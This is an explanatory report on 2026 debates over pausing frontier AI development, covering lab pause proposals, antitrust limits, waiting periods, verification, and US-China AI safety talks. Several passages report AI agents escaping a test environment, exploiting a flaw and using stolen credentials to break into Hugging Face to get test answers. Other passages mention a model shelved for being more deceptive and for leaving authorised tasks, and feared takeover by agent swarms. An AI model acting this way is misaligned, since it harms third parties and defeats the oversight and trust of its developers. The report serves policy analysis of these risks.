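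The list of signatories later grew to 1,386 and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

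The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Some signatories run the companies that would have to stop, so their reluctance to do so needs explaining.

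### Why a company may not stop alone

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a numerical example of the reasoning. In the example, Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. By those estimates, if Anthropic stops and the competitor carries on, the risk of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%.

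This assumes that stopping has no effect on anyone else. Let m be the chance that the others stop too, and suppose that no disaster occurs if they do. The risk after stopping is then 40% × (1 − m), which is below 20% if m is above one half. If the competitor's risk were 25% instead of 40%, m would only have to be above one fifth. For a company that is no safer than its competitors, any chance above zero is enough. The case for carrying on therefore depends on the company believing that it is much more careful than the others, and every company has an interest in believing that. A leading company also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

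In the autumn, an essay by the writer Scott Alexander against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") started a long argument. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his case before disputing it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that humanity's chances would then depend on the most safety-minded companies being ahead, which they can't be if they have stopped and their most worried employees have resigned. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that caution is expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford it.

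Vitalik Buterin objected that this plan is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate. Both groups think of themselves as the good guys and conclude that they should build powerful AI first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he instead proposes that people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that considers itself careful tries to stay ahead, they all end up racing. The plan also requires the winner to have enough of a lead at the end to spend time on safety, and in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

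The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a version in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, without first negotiating a definition with anyone. If nobody follows, it loses some weeks or months but not its place in the industry. It would lose much more by leaving the field, so this kind of pause makes sense at a much lower m. The company would still have to decide what counts as others following, and competition would give it a reason to decide quickly that they hadn't.

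### What competition law allows

Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is for the most safety-minded companies to "work out a pause among themselves", as Pace (2026) quotes him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Each company would need some way to check that the others had stopped, and they would have to avoid breaking the law.

American competition law lets a company delay its own models. It also lets competitors lobby the government together, so they could publish the July letter safely. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to hold back better models for three months, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits.

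Safety is a weak defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to hold back technology, by not competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made the air dirtier, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect people, but companies would take a large legal risk by relying on this difference.

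Companies have more freedom to share safety research, report incidents to one another and adopt common tests, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation. Government approval is the surest protection for a joint slowdown. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the federal government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and shield them from antitrust suits. Congress could also write a new antitrust exemption.

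### The incidents and the September call

A week before the July letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They found an unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July.

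Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

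Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading company first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments while still refusing China advanced chips. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and needed government support. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. That step matters for the later ones because evaluators inside each company could tell the other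 companies whether it was keeping its word.

Axios reported in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the call. Their support showed that the idea had spread beyond critics of the industry, but endorsing a slowdown does not commit anyone to when they will slow down or by how much.

### A law that binds every company

On 30 November Amodei proposed more specific legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model (one at the edge of current capabilities) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

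The most novel proposal was a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would also bind the company's American competitors, so it would not have to wonder whether they were waiting too, or make a private agreement with them that might break competition law.

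Somebody has to check that developers observe the waiting period, because a developer could cheat by using the new model early or by claiming that it was only slightly better than the old one and therefore exempt. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety tests. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would be penalized. The hash proves which version the developer registered and when, but the auditor would still need access to the company's computers to see which models its researchers were using.

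The power to block training would require harder judgements. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports such a power but sees no way to avoid disputed decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, which officials can measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

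Legislation may also come too late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to 12 months. He therefore advises campaigners to press the companies to act without the federal government, or to seek a law in California, and to seek federal action mainly if a much worse incident occurs.

### What the companies did

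OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and the engineers could return to their old jobs only after those teams met set security criteria. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping.

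OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a product launch because of a safety test is real restraint, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and holding back a release does not by itself slow the research that leads to the next model.

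Anthropic's largest step came with the November essay, in which Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models.

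### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its forecasters use a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. They simulate the companies with and without the delay, compare when they reach a given capability, and report the median difference because the results vary widely. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

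It is so small because Anthropic's research continues. A simpler calculation, which is not the group's own, shows why this matters. Suppose the new model will make research g times as fast as it is with the old one. If the company gets the new model D days late, it falls behind by

D × (1 − 1/g)

With D = 42 and g = 1.06, the loss is a little over two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss from the same six-week delay would be three weeks. A short delay therefore gains more time once AI contributes more to research, and it gains the most if the company also stops its other capabilities research.

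A waiting period can buy more than a single delay because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
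| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two figures for the longer wait are Lifland's and cover Amodei's whole range of 60 to 90 days. Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, the wait gains much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

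These results come from one model, whose developers recently had to revise their forecasts. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the developers' expected date for fully automated AI research to 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The exact number of days is not very reliable. The comparison between delaying a training run and halting research is more reliable, because it depends mainly on what people keep doing in the meantime.

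### Capture, China and the power to stop

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor. It would be strongest if the rules covered small developers, or if a few large companies could choose the evaluators.

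Other parts of the plan fit the charge badly. A waiting period for much stronger models would slow the leading company most and give its rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking protection from regulators would more likely ask for one weak federal law and a shield from lawsuits. Whatever Amodei's motives, lawmakers can deal with much of the problem by exempting developers far from the frontier.

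A second objection is that any slowdown helps China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay could use up to a quarter of it. But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it gives China very little. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. His answer is adequate for delays of weeks or months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead could last, so he wants a pause now followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China.

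The mathematician Olle Häggström has a different objection, that Anthropic is asking the government to impose something the company could do itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a point of no return, waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by only 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

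Supporting a rule that one wouldn't follow alone isn't hypocritical. A fisherman can vote for a catch limit and still fish until it takes effect, because his restraint alone would not save the stock. But the comparison is imperfect, since one leading AI company might cause the catastrophe by itself. Amodei says he would stop if he believed that nobody could build AI safely, and he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He and Häggström therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. Competition explains why Anthropic might choose a shorter wait than the one in the proposed law, but not why 14 days is the right length rather than 30.

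### What a small delay can show

A delay that gains two days could still change what competitors expect. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's trust game, a player should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic would keep to a joint slowdown, and that a sincere Anthropic would announce a delay like this one 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. After the announcement, OpenAI's confidence should rise to 56%. If an insincere Anthropic would announce the delay half the time, because the publicity is good and the company gives up little, OpenAI's confidence should rise only to 34%.

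How much a delay reveals therefore depends on what the company gives up and whether outsiders can check it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. That makes the delay a less impressive sacrifice, but it is encouraging for executives who want to slow down and fear how shareholders will react.

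One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was going to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. Resident evaluators could show more reliably whether a pause was real by reporting how the computers were used. Anthropic's record gives competitors some reason to want such proof. The Next Web recounted that in the first half of 2026 the company weakened its safety pledge, called for an industry slowdown and then released a powerful model.

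Safety practices can also spread without an agreement between companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that a company at the frontier also induces others to race towards superintelligence. The 14-day wait is a good candidate for copying because companies would give up little by adopting it, and Lifland values it as practice for longer waits.

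Anthropic would tell its competitors more if it said what it wanted in return, for example by offering to add a month to its delay if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. But such an offer could cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A company can avoid this danger by making the offer to the government instead and asking for a rule that would make all the companies wait.

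## Talks and agreements between the United States and China

A slowdown in AI development that lasts longer than American companies' lead over Chinese companies needs an agreement with China. The two governments distrust each other, but their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time.

### Cooperating without trust

Rivals can cooperate when they want some of the same things. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked hospitals in both the United States and China, neither government would gain, and each would want an early warning. An agreement to limit AI training is harder to keep, because each side would like to break it secretly while the other obeys it.

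Reciprocity helps with this problem. Each side keeps the agreement only as long as the other does, so a cheat loses the benefits once the other side notices. As an invented example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 a month to each state. A cheat gets 15 a month until the other side finds out, after which the agreement ends and is worth nothing. Let δ be the chance that an honest agreement survives from one month to the next, since a new president or a war could end it anyway, and let d be the number of months before anyone notices the cheating. Honesty is then worth 10/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth 15(1 − δᵈ)/(1 − δ), so keeping the agreement pays when

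δᵈ ≥ 1/3

If the other side notices cheating within a month, a 33% chance of survival is enough. The chance has to be 69% if detection takes three months and 83% if it takes six, so fast detection makes up for a lot of missing trust. But if a secret lead in AI were worth 1,000 a month instead of 15, δᵈ would have to be at least 0.99, and reciprocity would hardly deter anyone from cheating.

Another way to manage without trust is to start with small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The consultant George Chen recommended this for trade in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He thought the two governments might start with farm goods, which are easier than AI or chips, and build "more mutual trust" from there. For AI, they could begin by warning each other about accidents, then compare safety tests, then let inspectors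 into one data centre each, and only later limit training. The drawback is that this would be slow. If each step took six months to negotiate, the limits would arrive in two years, which is too late for someone who fears a takeover within one.

### What inspectors could check

Verification works best on things that are large, rare and hard to move. Advanced AI chips are a good candidate because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory, though they would also have to visit the factories in China that make Chinese chips. Chips already in use would be harder to record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A register that began by asking owners to declare their chips could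 miss a similar number.

Inspectors could check roughly where a registered chip is by timing how long it takes to respond to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the computer that sent the signal. In late 2025, Nvidia developed optional software that estimates a chip's location. The method can show that a chip has probably not left the country, but not which building it is in or what it is computing. It also can't locate a chip that is disconnected from the network, so inspectors would need to investigate chips that stop responding, many of which would be broken.

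Unregistered chips still need buildings and electricity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. One with 1,000 chips uses about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. The table combines detection estimates from MIRI's treaty drafters with a simple calculation of what the hidden chips could do, assuming that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last two columns use MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and the 10²⁶ operations above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a training run.

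| Hidden H100s | Could intelligence agencies find them? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A limit of 10²⁶ would be fairly easy to enforce, because breaking it within a few months would require a site that spies could probably find. A limit of 10²⁴ would be much harder to enforce, because a cheat could break it in under two weeks with a site that spies might miss. The stricter limit offers more protection if everyone obeys it, but governments that distrust each other may find the looser one easier to accept. Both limits would become harder to verify as chips and algorithms improved.

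In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings used in training. An inspector would pick some fingerprints at random, rerun the short stretch of training that should have produced each one, and see whether the results matched.

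A few hundred random checks can catch a large violation, but a small one takes many more. If 1% of a data centre's work broke the rules, 300 checks would miss it only 5% of the time. If 0.1% did, they would miss it 74% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to lower that to 5%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, which would take four months to exceed MIRI's limit. The checks work only if the owner can't tamper with the chips' records.

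*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One is security built into the chips, two are monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all six only 1.6% of the time. But a government that controlled a whole site could try to defeat several layers together. Baker and colleagues also warned that engineers had not yet built or seriously tested most of the equipment, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely more on spies, visits and the records that companies already keep.

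None of these methods would detect a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop. A limit on training runs also wouldn't stop a company from using a million copies of an existing model to do AI research. To limit that, inspectors would have to check how companies use their chips every day, and companies would worry about their secrets. To protect those secrets, both governments could examine a computer together and seal it inside the data centre. The computer would process the confidential records and report to the inspectors only whether the company had complied with the rules.

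### The summits of May and September

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump and Xi also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue "uncertain".

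American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new talks began on 20 September, when US treasury secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a formal dialogue and set up an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped to discuss protocols for the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state attackers. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the September talks the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

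Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for a three-day summit. Afterwards both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. They also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough and called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement "light on details".

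### How each government described the agreement

The American version below comes from a White House fact sheet, as described by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese version comes from the commerce ministry's explanation of the talks in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*.

| | White House | Chinese commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
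| Subject | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | By the end of November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | A communication channel |

The two versions match closely except on the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that far exceed human abilities. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's commerce ministry used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The difference could cause trouble if an American official argued that an accident with a less capable model was not an "SI incident".

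The ministry added that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue and that it was part of the trade consultations. AI came seventh in the ministry's list of ten results, after coal and financial services. Including the dialogue in the trade consultations has some advantages, since trade officials meet often and have deadlines. But neither man runs his country's armed forces or AI laboratories, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue might stop too.

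Soon afterwards Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, published an agenda for November, which Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted. People close to the Chinese negotiators said the negotiators had very little time in September and left the specific questions for the next session. The first was what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents a government would have to report, how quickly, what information it would share, and what would happen if it failed to report. The account also called for more countries to have a say in AI governance.

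This agenda is sensible because a channel is of little use until both sides know when to use it. The account also argued that reports are needed to create a record of past accidents, without which nobody could learn how the risks develop. Its tone on cooperation was optimistic. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could act before the federal government and build some of the trust that national talks would need.

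### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the following week's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in charge. This went further than the September announcements, which covered discussing risks and reporting incidents.

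Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI.

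Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Because the guardrails are undefined, the agreement doesn't restrict anyone yet.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports him saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no such military agreement. The promise would be almost impossible to verify, since a weapon that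 waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. Leaders may still mostly keep it, because few want to give a machine control of their armies.

It is unclear whether the separate session of the AI dialogue took place by the end of November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters story about Bessent mentions one. On 24 November, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Bessent may have counted the talks in Shenzhen as part of the dialogue. The leaders' remarks did not answer the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

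### Who answers the call

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that the threshold for reporting an incident was also unclear.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests that such a channel can help rivals avoid misunderstandings. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. They remained enemies, but neither wanted a nuclear war to begin by mistake. In 1967, when Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* during its war with Egypt, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why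 American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. The Soviets could then check his explanation by watching the planes.

Unlike Johnson, who knew where his aircraft were and could order them home, a government may know nothing about an incident inside a private AI company, and the company may not understand it either. In July, OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. A hotline would not have helped during those days because nobody in Washington could have explained what was happening. An AI channel therefore needs a domestic rule that makes companies report incidents quickly to their own government.

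The July incident also helps test where the reporting threshold should lie. If the threshold were damage in the other country, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing, because the agents broke into an American-based company. If it were any escape by a capable model, Washington would have had to report an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal the software flaw involved, which Chinese hackers could use before anyone repaired it. A reasonable compromise would be to report every case in which an agent leaves its developer's control and reaches the public internet. The first message would include instructions for recognising and blocking the agent, and details of the flaw could wait until a repair was ready.

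If the threshold were too low and each government sent hundreds of alerts a year about minor faults, officials on the other side would soon stop reading them carefully. A channel also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests by the same few officials on each side would make such refusals less likely, though they could not force a government to answer during a quarrel.

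### Each side's view of the other

Neither government has offered to pause AI development. Bessent said in September that the laboratories were responsible for their own products and could slow down whenever they liked. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi was more open to regulation and asked for coordination and human control, but he did not commit China to any limit on training.

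American officials see Chinese AI as part of the danger. Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He did not think this affected the agreement on human control of military force. But his view leaves little room for a slowdown, because it implies that any loss of the lead makes Americans less safe.

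Many Chinese commentators think Washington wants to talk only because it is losing. According to Asia Times, state media and other commentators said in July that the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. In November, three days before the leaders met, the US commerce department announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips.

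In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He argues that there is a different obstacle to this in the United States, an idea that has become American policy. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support this argument, although Bessent's plan to compare tests before release was a small move in the direction Abiri wants.

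China's complaint about the chip limits and America's complaint about Chinese hacking both have some basis. Each government treats the other's hostility as fixed and its own as a response, so each waits for the other to show good faith first. A small step that doesn't depend on chips, such as jointly defining a serious AI incident, would let both governments act at the same time.

### Objections to talking

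Talks can leak useful knowledge. An American laboratory might have to describe its hardest tasks, and the techniques that bring out a model's full ability, to explain how it tests for hacking ability. A Chinese developer could use the same tasks to train a model to hack better. The governments therefore have good reason to be careful about what they share, and could start with methods that companies and public institutes have already published and with ways to detect that an agent is escaping or lying. Americans would also gain if Chinese laboratories tested their models more thoroughly, since few of those laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

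A second worry is that a dishonest government could use the talks to gain time. This has little force at present, because neither side has agreed to slow down, so a government gains no extra time by negotiating in bad faith. The worry becomes serious once an agreement limits training, because the limit would hold back an honest state while a cheat continued. How much a cheat could gain depends on verification. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would need three years to perform 10²⁶ operations and would risk discovery throughout. A stolen algorithm that needed a hundredth of the computation would cut that to 12 days. A careful agreement would therefore protect research secrets as well as count chips, and let either side resume quickly if it found cheating.

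Talks may also reassure the public too much. A voter who hears that Trump and Xi have agreed on guardrails could easily assume that somebody is now restraining AI companies, and may see less need for laws. Politicians have a reason to encourage this impression, since a friendly summit is popular and requires little of them. Refusing to talk would be a poor remedy, because it would leave the two countries without a way to warn each other. Journalists and legislators can instead ask what the agreement requires. So far it requires the two governments to meet and to set up a channel. If the governments published the threshold for an alert and the names of the offices that will answer, outsiders could at least tell after the next serious accident whether anyone had used the channel.
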